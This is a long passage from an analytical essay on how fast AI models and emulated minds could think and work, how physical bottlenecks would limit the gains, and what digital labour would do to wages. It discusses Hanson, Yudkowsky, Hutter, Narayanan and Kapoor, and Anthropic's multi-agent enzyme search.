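| Claude Fable 5, ordinary service | 68 | 51 | 20 times | 13 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 150 | 110 | 45 times | 28 times |
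| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips | 750 | 560 | 225 times | 140 times |
| Kimi K3 on Cerebras chips | 1,000–2,000 | 750–1,500 | 300–600 times | 190–375 times |

At 560 words a second, GPT-5.6 Sol could write a 10,000-word lease in 18 seconds, while a lawyer would need about 40 minutes to read it.

The last two columns are not speed-up factors, because a person who speaks 150 words a minute isn't thinking at 150 words a minute. *Ultra Instinct* cites an estimate that people consciously take in only about ten bits a second, roughly one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol would be 750 times as fast as a human. But the same essay puts the information arriving through a person's senses at a billion bits a second, and people do nearly all the work of sorting through it without using words.

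Tokens are also a poor unit of thought for AI models. If one model needs 500 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem and another needs 50, the second finishes first even if it generates tokens at a fifth of the speed. Many tokens go into drafts and reasoning that the user never reads. Models also have to wait for programs to run and web pages to load, and generating tokens faster doesn't shorten those waits.

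A model that writes a hundred times faster than a person talks can still be slower to start answering in a chat. *Ultra Instinct* gives a delay of about half a second before a typical large model produces its first token, while people in conversation react to each other in a tenth to a fifth of a second.

### Time to finish a task

A better measure is the wall-clock time that a model needs for a task, compared with the time that a competent person needs to do the same task equally well:

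task speed = human working time / AI wall-clock time

In Cerebras's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol running on Cerebras chips took 11 hours and 11 minutes to finish Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol produced output eleven times as fast but finished the test only seven times as fast. On a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, Er reports that the Cerebras service finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service for the same model.

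Those tests compare AI systems with each other. Protein design allows a comparison with people. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do, and protein engineers have typically needed months to design one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a session in which Claude models worked on such designs for 48 hours. If engineers need three months for one target and the session is enough for one target, the models were about 45 times faster in calendar time. But three months contain only about 520 working hours, so the formula above gives a task speed of about 11. The models also had up to 12,500 hours of chip time, equivalent to about 260 chips running for the whole session, and they used existing design programs for much of the work.

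Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. The human time measures the length of the task and not the agent's speed, since an agent could take ten minutes or ten hours and count as equally successful.

Failures also add to the time a task takes. If an agent needs t hours per attempt, succeeds with probability p, and is restarted as soon as it fails, the average time to a success is t/p. At a 46 per cent success rate, this is a little over twice the time of one attempt. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but agents probably complete some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, in which case retrying rarely helps. Udinmwen also reports that agents fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one category, and they may not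 yet be able to complete most of those at any speed.

### Why fast answers cost more

The companies that serve these models could often answer one customer faster than they do. To produce a token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from memory to its processing circuits. As Er explains, this transfer is the main limit on the speed of large models on the graphics chips that most data centres use. But once the parameters have arrived, the chip can use them to produce the next token for many customers at once.

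Suppose that moving the parameters takes 10 milliseconds, and that each customer adds a tenth of a millisecond, because the chip also has to fetch the text of that customer's conversation in processed form. With b customers sharing the chip, each step takes

10 + 0.1b milliseconds

and every customer receives one token per step. The table follows from that.

| Customers sharing the chip | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total | Relative cost per token |
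|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 92 |
| 10 | 91 | 909 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9,091 | 1 |

A customer who has the chip to themselves gets about twice the speed they would get as one of a hundred customers sharing it, at about 50 times the price. These numbers are invented, and real chips run into other limits when they serve a great many customers, but they have the same kind of trade-off. The price increase in this example is much larger than under Hanson's rule, where doubling the speed doubles the cost.

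Cerebras avoids the transfer by keeping the parameters in fast memory on the chip itself. Each chip is the size of a dinner plate but holds only 44 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 needs 59 of them. A token passes through the chips in order, so if only one customer were using the model, 58 chips would be idle at any moment. According to SnipVote, Cerebras keeps them busy by feeding in requests from several customers at once. This makes high speed cheaper than it would be on ordinary chips, but the price per customer still depends on how many customers share the cost of the 59 chips.

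Emulations could not share hardware this way. Conversations with one AI model all use the same parameters, but each emulated person would have a different set of synapses, which would need its own transfer from memory. Even copies of one person would diverge as soon as they formed different memories. So the low price of slow AI today doesn't imply that slow emulations would be cheap.

### Nine hundred and fifty agents

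Much of the apparent speed of current AI comes from running many copies at once. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had found an unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The scientists had given the agents one brief, to look for new types of reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how one agent planned and carried out each task, a second checked it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They gathered about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

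The search took 21.5 hours and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, an average of about 2,800 tokens a second. If the agents wrote all of those tokens, a single agent at Claude Fable 5's rate of 68 a second would have needed 37 days, about 40 times as long. The speed-up came entirely from running many agents at once. If all 949 sessions had run for the full 21.5 hours, each would have averaged about three tokens a second, slightly slower than a person talks. But most sessions probably lasted much less than 21 hours, with a few dozen running at once.

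This kind of work suits copies because they can read different stretches of DNA without waiting for each other. The discovery itself was more sequential. An agent looking at the DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Having more copies made it more likely that one would look in the right place, but could not have shortened those steps much.

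EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* reports that, in a collaboration between OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, 1,946 agents turned existing results on mouse brains into leads for new experiments in 32 minutes. If each agent worked the whole time, together they did over 1,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about six weeks without a break.

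There is disagreement about how much credit the agents deserve for Anthropic's result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits them with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The technical report, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, calls the agents autonomous, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) points out that the report describes two phases. The search ran without human intervention. In the analysis that followed, the scientists gave the directions while Claude wrote and ran the code. People did all the laboratory work, and nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does.

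Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found the same thing and shared unpublished work on it with Claude. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking it, but he suspects the search relied on more human guidance and prior knowledge than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin calls such systems very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field" and notes that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

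None of this changes the 21.5-hour figure, but it does affect what the figure should be compared with. Mestre's team had studied these enzymes for four years, which is about 1,600 times as long, but that ratio is not a meaningful speed-up. The team was not searching a database for four years, and Anthropic's figure leaves out the time its scientists spent choosing the question, directing the later analysis and testing the result. A fair measure of task speed would require knowing how many hours experts with the same database and software would take to produce the same 19 reports, and no one has measured that.

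## How much history would fit into one calendar year?

If everyone in a society ran at 1,000 times human speed, each of them would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. A thousand years ago, Cnut was king of England. But all that thinking might not bring a thousand years' worth of change, because faster thinking doesn't make crops grow or concrete set any faster. The amount of history in a calendar year would depend on how much of it has to wait for physical processes like these.

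### Doublings that speed themselves up

Solomonoff's 1985 argument for runaway progress relied on adding more machine researchers. In 1996 Yudkowsky gave a version with faster ones, which Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes. Computing speed doubles every two years, and at some point AIs as capable as humans take over the research. Two years later their chips are twice as fast, and so are they. The next doubling again takes them two years of work, but only one year on the calendar. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

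2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

The researchers' speed would become infinite after four calendar years, with nearly all of the increase coming at the end. After ten doublings, they are 1,024 times as fast as a human, with only 34 hours of the four years left. The twentieth doubling lasts two minutes and takes them past a million times human speed. By then they have lived through just forty years of their own time.

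Two minutes is very little time in which to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. The series works only if all of the following hold:

- The AIs are as good at chip research as the people they replace.
- A mind speeds up as much as its chips do, even when chips improve by doing more things at once.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, although researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.
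- Experiments, chip factories and the customers who pay for them all speed up along with the researchers.
- Physics always leaves room for a faster chip.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, set out several of these himself. He imagined moving the whole economy, including investors and customers, onto the chips that it makes, and giving it robots whose hands and sensors improve at the same rate. If y is the amount of subjective time that the researchers have lived through, and computing speed grows exponentially with y, then in suitable units

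dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

where t is calendar time and C is the date at which y becomes infinite. In this imagined economy a pause in progress hardly matters to anyone outside. If chips stopped improving for ten subjective years when the researchers were running at 1,000 times human speed, the pause would last less than four days.

Yudkowsky also explained why today's chip engineers, who already use computers, don't get the same effect. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had sealed computers from ten years in the future, chips might double every 17 months instead of every 18. But if the engineers were themselves running on chips from six doublings ahead, they would work 64 times as fast.

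Yudkowsky offered the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a forecast. He explained this (Yudkowsky, 1998) after Hanson (1998) criticized the series in the mailing list post *Singularity*, and added that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever. He still considered it a pessimistic projection because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and minds that were smarter as well as faster.

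Hanson objected that the pace of chip improvement had not risen in proportion to the number of people working on it. He doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would double the pace. He later wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that where people have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress seems to grow more like the square root of their number, and that making researchers faster would also bring diminishing returns. Solomonoff had guessed the opposite in an afterthought to his 1985 paper, suggesting that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive because its parts could share ideas far better than separate scientists can by talking.

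The square root may be too pessimistic for speed. If extra researchers add little because they duplicate each other's work, a single faster team avoids the problem. It still faces the same difficulty if the cause is that the remaining ideas are harder to find.

However, diminishing returns of this size would not stop the runaway. The table compares the original series with three variations. All four start with researchers at human speed and a first doubling that takes two years.

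| Assumption | Calendar years to 1,000 times human speed | Calendar years to a million times |
|---|---|---|
| Original series | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Progress rises with the square root of speed | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Six months of each doubling is factory time that never shortens | 8.0 | 13 |
| Each doubling needs twice as much research as the last | 20 | 40 |

With square-root returns, each doubling still takes less time than the last, and speed becomes infinite after about 6.8 years instead of four. A fixed delay prevents speed from ever becoming infinite. Once thinking takes almost no time, speed doubles every six months for as long as physics allows, which is still very fast by today's standards.

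### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson has a separate argument for very rapid change, based on how long the world economy took to double in the past. He gives the doubling times in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

| Era | Doubling time | Compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast |
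| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times as fast |

Hanson writes that if another jump of the same size is coming, the economy's doubling time will soon fall to between a week and a month. The numbers in the table give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

The shorter times match those in an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In Hanson's preferred fit, the industrial economy is still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, and output then doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next era. A simpler fit in the same paper, which adds four growth curves together, puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years. The average errors of the two fits are 1.7 and 1.8 per cent, so the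 data hardly favour one forecast over the other. The economy also hasn't sped up as the preferred fit implies, since world output grew by about 3 per cent a year in the 2010s, which means doubling about every 23 years.

The data are also thin. For most of the period, "output" is population multiplied by a standard of living that economists assume hardly changed. Only two population estimates cover the time from two million years ago until about 10,000 BC. In a comment under Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who has modelled long-run growth says the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal argument. There have been only two jumps to learn from, and Hanson himself calls the pattern a weak clue. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement in which the economy doubles "every few months or faster" after a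 transition of about a decade.

Hanson's economic explanation for a jump is stronger than the historical pattern. Raising and educating a worker takes about twenty years, so factories and machines can multiply faster than the people who operate them, and each extra machine adds less than the one before. If factories could also make workers, this limit would disappear. Hanson adds that computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, which would make each new worker cheaper than the last. The explanation would hold even if ems ran at human speed and none were unusually clever.

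A simple growth model gives an idea of the speed. Suppose that workers are no longer scarce, so that output rises in proportion to the stock of machines and buildings, K. If people reinvest a share i of output, and machines never wear out, then

growth rate = i × (yearly output / K)

Today the capital stock is worth roughly three years of output. Even if people reinvested all output, the economy would grow about 33 per cent a year and double in a little over two years. To double in a month, the stock would have to produce its own value in new equipment every six weeks, about 25 times as fast as now.

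Hanson thinks manufacturing could do this. He points to a 3D printer that can print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long to make, the printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. But a printer needs plastic, metal and electricity, and someone has to produce those as well.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib (2016). He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from natural resources to zoning laws. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the growth rate. In another Econlib post, he said the world economy would never double in a year, whatever happened with AI.

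In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He thinks a city or country that could dominate the world by removing the obstacles would have a strong incentive to do so. Caplan answered, again on Econlib, that faster growth runs into more obstacles, and sooner. Even if ems existed, he considered one in a million a generous probability for the economy doubling monthly, and he predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

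Hanson's reply shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, but the switch to industry took a few centuries and he expects this one to take years. Caplan never names a bottleneck that would hold growth to a few per cent. Yudkowsky asked him for one in a comment under the shorter post: what part of the economy could no technology double in a year? In the simple model, removing the shortage of workers could alone make growth many times faster, even with today's machines. Monthly doubling would also require much better machines, and Caplan's doubts are more convincing about that step.

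Monthly doubling couldn't last long on Earth. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the planet receives roughly 8,700 times as much from sunlight. If energy use doubled with the economy, it would match the sunlight reaching the planet after about 13 months. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time, though he doesn't say that energy limits would end it.

### Slow from inside, explosive from outside

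An em running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson takes as typical, would experience 83 years in a calendar month. If the em economy doubled every month, it would grow by about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, compared with 4.7 per cent a year for an economy that doubles every 15 years. The economy might therefore seem stagnant to an em for its whole career, even though it would grow 4,096-fold in a calendar year.

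That calendar year would still include twelve economic doublings, more than Hanson counts for either the whole foraging era or the whole farming era. At the industrial pace, twelve doublings would take 180 years. In subjective time, the same year would include a thousand years of fashions, friendships and political quarrels. Hanson relies on this difference when he defends the em era as worth studying. He argues that even if the era lasted only ten doublings, it would have at least ten subjective centuries of cultural change.

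Hutter calls people who live in the computer "insiders" and biological humans who watch from outside "outsiders". If the computer speeds up everything in the insiders' world equally, including their minds, surroundings and clocks, the only difference they can notice is that the outside world slows down. If the speed went to infinity, as in Yudkowsky's series, an endless subjective future would fit into a few calendar years, and to the insiders the outside world would gradually come to a halt.

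Hutter compares this to a black hole with the roles reversed. An astronaut who falls into a black hole reaches the centre in a finite time, but to a distant observer the astronaut seems to slow down forever. In Hutter's scenario, outsiders see everything happen in a finite time, but for the insiders it takes forever.

Outsiders could follow events for a while by recording what the insiders do and studying it in slow motion, although they would fall further behind. Insiders could slow down to talk to them. Hutter thinks the recording equipment would eventually fall behind too, and outsiders could then measure only crude statistics, such as how much heat the computers gave off. He also argues from information theory that an efficient society would compress its data to save memory, and that perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise. Outsiders would then see a physical process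 and might not recognize it as a society.

This seems right for extreme speeds but not for k = 1,000. A historian could cover a century of insider life in one long book, so an outsider could stay roughly up to date by reading ten such books a year. Most people know Roman history in less detail than that. At a million times human speed, each of those ten books would have to cover a hundred thousand years. Compression is also a weaker obstacle than Hutter suggests, since anyone with the right program can decompress the data into a readable message. Insiders who wanted outsiders to follow events could share the program.

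### Is a faster society a smarter one?

In "Can Intelligence Explode?", Hutter thinks that a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid increase in intelligence to far beyond the human level. In a uniformly sped-up world, everyone inside makes the same decisions as before, only sooner by the outsiders' clock.

He also considers a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. It can think longer about each thing it sees, so its decisions should be better reasoned, but it sees less in each subjective year, so they are less well informed. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers gives an extreme example. Researchers switch on an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human, then go home for a 72-hour weekend. By the time they return, it has spent over 8,200 subjective years alone. Kuipers jokes that it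 has most likely gone mad from boredom, then considers what might happen if it had found ways to educate itself and created companions to talk to.

How much extra thinking helps depends on the task. A player who has learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly gains nothing from a faster brain. Chess also has a perfect strategy in theory, but no human or computer can calculate it, so extra speed still improves play. Hutter leaves open whether real life has a similar limit on how well one can do, and how far below it humans are. If they were close to it, minds in the computer could differ from people only in speed and information, and an outsider with a good enough recording could understand everything that happened in the computer.

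More computing power could support a larger population instead of faster minds. A larger society should invent more each year, although Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions get wiser as more people take part. He expects much smarter machines to be possible, but a society could fit a thousand years of history into one calendar year even if none of its members were cleverer than people are now.

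### What faster thinking cannot shorten

Most real projects include steps that run at their own pace. Let s be the share of a project that cannot speed up, measured by how long its steps take when people work at human speed. If everything else goes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up the whole machine. The table gives the result for different values of s and k.

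| Share that cannot speed up | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If 5 per cent of the work could not be sped up, digital minds running at 1,000 times human speed would fit only about 20 years of progress into a calendar year. Running them at a million times human speed would barely change that. Cutting the 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the total to about 91 years, even at 1,000 times human speed.

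Suppose a research project takes ten years at human speed, including six months of laboratory work that can't be sped up. At k = 1,000, the nine and a half years of thinking shrink to three and a half days, and the project takes just over six months. The researchers spend nearly all of that time waiting for results, and the wait feels like 500 years to them.

Many common steps in research and engineering would seem very slow at this speed. A human cell in a laboratory dish takes about a day to divide, or 2.7 subjective years. An advanced computer chip spends roughly three months in the factory, which would be 250 years for the engineer who designed it. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would keep the researchers waiting for 5,000 subjective years.

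Some delays come from people rather than physics. Someone has to volunteer for the drug trial, a regulator has to read the results, and neighbours may have a month to object to a new factory. People decide how long these steps take, so a government could shorten them by law. But the month is meant to give neighbours time to think, and they still think at ordinary speed. Hanson expects competition to favour organizations that put fast minds in charge and push slow committees aside.

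### Ways round the bottlenecks

The formula treats s as fixed, but researchers facing a 500-year wait would look for other ways to do the work. They might replace an experiment with a simulation. This works well when scientists know the equations and have enough computing power to solve them, as with airflow over a wing, but badly when either is missing, as with a new drug's effects on the whole body. Simulations also take time to run, and a mind at k = 1,000 would experience a one-hour run as a six-week wait.

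Trials can run side by side. If a laboratory tests a hundred versions of a material one after another, and each test takes a week, it needs about two years. With a hundred sets of equipment, it can test them all in one week, but it can't use the first result to choose the second version. However, the researchers would have 19 subjective years each week to plan the next hundred, so they might choose much better ones.

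A robot two millimetres tall could keep up with a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, so it could assemble small parts or move samples very quickly. But it could not make glue dry or a cell divide any sooner. Larger machines would still have to move at roughly their present speeds.

Work can also happen in a different order. A team could prepare a plan for each possible outcome instead of waiting for a result, and a company could start building a factory before it knew which of three designs was best. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* that digital people could speed up or slow down particular teams so that every part of a project was ready when it was needed.

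Karnofsky also answers the objection that digital people have no hands. He argues that they could cause explosive growth by doing only the jobs that go into making more computers, which are mining, design, manufacturing and energy production. He thinks robots could in principle do all the physical parts. This addresses a shortage of human workers, but not the time it takes to smelt ore or etch a chip.

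Hanson thinks that fields which depend only moderately on physical processes would slow down only slightly, because they could spend more money to make up for the delay. If so, s would vary greatly between fields and would be lower where extra spending could reduce delays. Mathematics, software, philosophy and literature might get close to the full thousand years of progress in one calendar year. Medicine might get ten or twenty, and a study that follows children into adulthood would get one. Ambitious researchers would presumably move to the faster fields.

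### The dispute over speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that bottlenecks of this kind will keep AI's effects slow. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because engineers couldn't safely expand each round of testing very much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in knowledge that comes from experiments on people or organizations, from drug tests to economic policy, because societies will not let AI scale up such experiments rapidly.

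The forecasters reply that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. They conclude that self-driving cars took decades because AI needed far more data than a person does, and they see no reason why future AI should need so much. They make the same argument about social science, where a chatbot that has hundreds of millions of conversations a day might learn a lot about people without formal experiments.

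The teenager is a good counterexample to a limit on learning, even though teenagers start with sixteen years of experience of moving objects, but a weaker counterexample to a limit on proving that a car is safe. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a company needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, however quickly the software learned. Parallel trials would help, since ten thousand cars driving 100,000 miles each could cover a billion miles in a year, but a city would first have to accept that many unproven cars on its roads.

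The two sides also disagree about who sets the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They give safety as a major reason. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in practice.

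The forecasters think that the boldest users matter more than the most cautious. They cite a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. They care most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies in particular face little regulation and already use their own models to develop the next ones.

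Each side may be right about a different share s. An AI company that improves its software mainly needs thinking and computer time, so its bottleneck could be small. A hospital needs evidence from patients and the trust of its doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects come mainly from its use in the world, so faster research wouldn't speed up those effects much. The forecasters believe that rapid research would produce systems good enough to get around the remaining delays, partly by helping to cut red tape. Nobody can test this until the research produces such systems.

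### A century in a few years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in just a few years. This is a much more modest claim than a thousand years of progress in one. Fitting a century into five years requires progress 20 times as fast. Minds running at 1,000 times human speed could achieve that if just under 5 per cent of the work could not be sped up.

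More research does not always mean more progress. In the essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but say it is unclear how much progress this brings. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, on which today's AI depends. The essay also cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. The AI Futures Project accepts that conformity could slow AI research. It also agrees that AI's part in the research will grow gradually, but expects the growth to become very fast.

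Even a clear rise in the pace of AI research would be hard to interpret. Yudkowsky's series would double the pace after its first step, but research with a severe bottleneck could also double its pace. If AI left about 44 per cent of the work unchanged and made the rest ten times as fast, research as a whole would go twice as fast. In the series, the pace would keep rising as the models improved, but with this bottleneck it could never exceed 2.25 times the original.

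## Could biological humans still earn or own enough to live on?

Nearly everyone lives on income from work or property, either their own or that of a relative or taxpayer who supports them. Digital minds would compete with people for work, but they would also earn money for whoever owned the machines they ran on. They could therefore cut a person's wage while multiplying the value of her pension fund.

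### The hardware ceiling on wages

Suppose that the hardware, electricity and cooling for the lawyer's copy cost $2 per hour of the copy's own time. A firm that needs an hour of work on a lease can buy it from the copy's owner for $2 plus a profit margin, and competition between owners would push that margin towards zero. The firm then has no reason to pay the lawyer more than $2 for the same work. If she gets through as much in an hour as the copy does in three, she can charge up to $6. In general,

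highest wage = c × r

where c is the cost of an hour of digital thought and r is the number of those hours it takes to match one hour of the person's work.

For emulations, this ceiling on wages is still very high. On the estimates in the 2026 essay on whole brain emulation, an hour of emulated thought would cost at least $8,000 on current chips. If computing halved in price every two years, the cost would fall to $2 in about 24 years. AI models that do legal work without copying a brain could lower the ceiling much sooner.

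The speed-up factor k does not appear in the formula because, under Hanson's rule, cost rises in proportion to speed. The table illustrates this using the $2 cost.

| Minds (N) | Speed (k) | Hours of thought per calendar hour | Cost per hour of thought | Time for a 40-hour job that one mind must do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | $2 | 40 hours |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | $2 | 24 minutes |
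| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $2 | 2.4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $2 | 2.4 minutes |

The first three rows put the same amount of work on the market at the same price, so they have the same effect on wages. The fourth adds a thousand times as much work. While digital minds are scarce, an hour of work can sell for much more than $2, and the price falls as owners add more minds or faster ones. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for this fall:

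wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

A is the level of technology, L the amount of labour, K the stock of machines and buildings, and a and b are fractions. Digital minds add N × k to L. If a is 0.6 and nothing else changes, a thousandfold increase in labour cuts the wage by 94 per cent. Owners stop adding digital minds when an hour of work sells for only what it costs them to supply.

Speed matters when a customer is in a hurry. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, claims that an em with three years to solve a problem will always beat a human with one day. But those three years of thought would cost about $48,000 in this example. Nobody would spend that on an ordinary lease, so the lawyer could still compete for that job by charging $1.90 an hour. A low rate would not help her in a patent race, an auction or a trade on fresh news, because the first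 to finish takes everything.

Slow work could sell for less than the ceiling even without a race. If investments doubled every month, as Hanson expects, a customer would value work delivered in three months only an eighth as much as the same work delivered today. A client running at 1,000 times human speed would experience the lawyer's two-day turnaround as five and a half years.

### Hanson's subsistence wage

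In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson built this ceiling into a model of the whole economy. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where L now counts human workers plus the machines that can replace them, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital. At first a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until the last one only just pays for itself. From then on,

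wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a computer

The second term is there because the owner also has to recover the value the machine loses as newer ones get cheaper. If interest is 5 per cent a year and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous decline of about 35 per cent a year), a $44,000 machine that works day and night has to earn about $17,500 a year, or $2 an hour. Two years later the same machine costs $22,000, and the wage is $1 an hour.

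In Hanson's model, with numbers he considers conservative, economic growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year. Output doubles every 18 months while wages halve every two years. In a second version of the model, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. If jobs are ranked by that advantage, and it is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up, machines could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years.

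In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. This requires only about a thousand scanned people competing for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. According to a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, it also requires that enough ems agree to copy themselves and that they don't organize to keep wages up. Extra pay for talent would mostly disappear, because owners could copy a brilliant lawyer as cheaply as a mediocre janitor. Hanson concludes that an em economy would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than ours.

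An em can live on this wage because it needs only hardware and power. A person who works 2,000 hours a year at $2 an hour earns $4,000. To earn $15,000, she would have to work more than 20 hours a day.

Shulman and Bostrom use the 2001 result to argue that redistribution could become a matter of life and death, for obsolete digital minds as well as for humans. They add that digital minds could multiply until no amount of aid was enough. If a government paid every mind an equal basic income from a fixed fund and the number of minds doubled each month, the payment would fall by a factor of 4,096 in a year. Aid to humans would also look expensive compared with aid to digital minds. In their example, the energy that supports one person for a month might support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

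### What would the wage buy?

A wage of $2 need not mean poverty if machines make everything else cheap too. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes the best case for this. He assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Some work is a bottleneck, such as producing food or energy, and has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Other work is supplementary, such as crafts or hospitality. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. If all work is of that kind, output becomes

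Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is now the output from one unit of computing. Each worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace her, which is the hardware ceiling again. Q keeps growing and H does not, so wages become a vanishing share of income.

But in Restrepo's model, total wages don't fall below their old level. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they did before. So if they earned less than that outside the zone, the economy could produce more by moving them in. Competitive markets in the model already maximize output, so total wages must be at least as high as before. This protects workers as a group, but someone whose rare skill used to earn a high salary can still lose most of it.

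In Hanson's model, wages keep falling because they follow the price of a computer, which never stops falling. In Restrepo's model, wages eventually settle at a fixed level because the computing power needed to replace a worker and the output from each unit of computing both do. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that wages could rise or fall after full automation, depending on returns to scale (whether doubling every input doubles output), how much natural resources matter and the direction of technical change.

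Restrepo's argument is weakest on natural resources. If people in the zone without AI need farmland, they have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this, but he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. He also points out that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. However, people who own no land would not earn rent.

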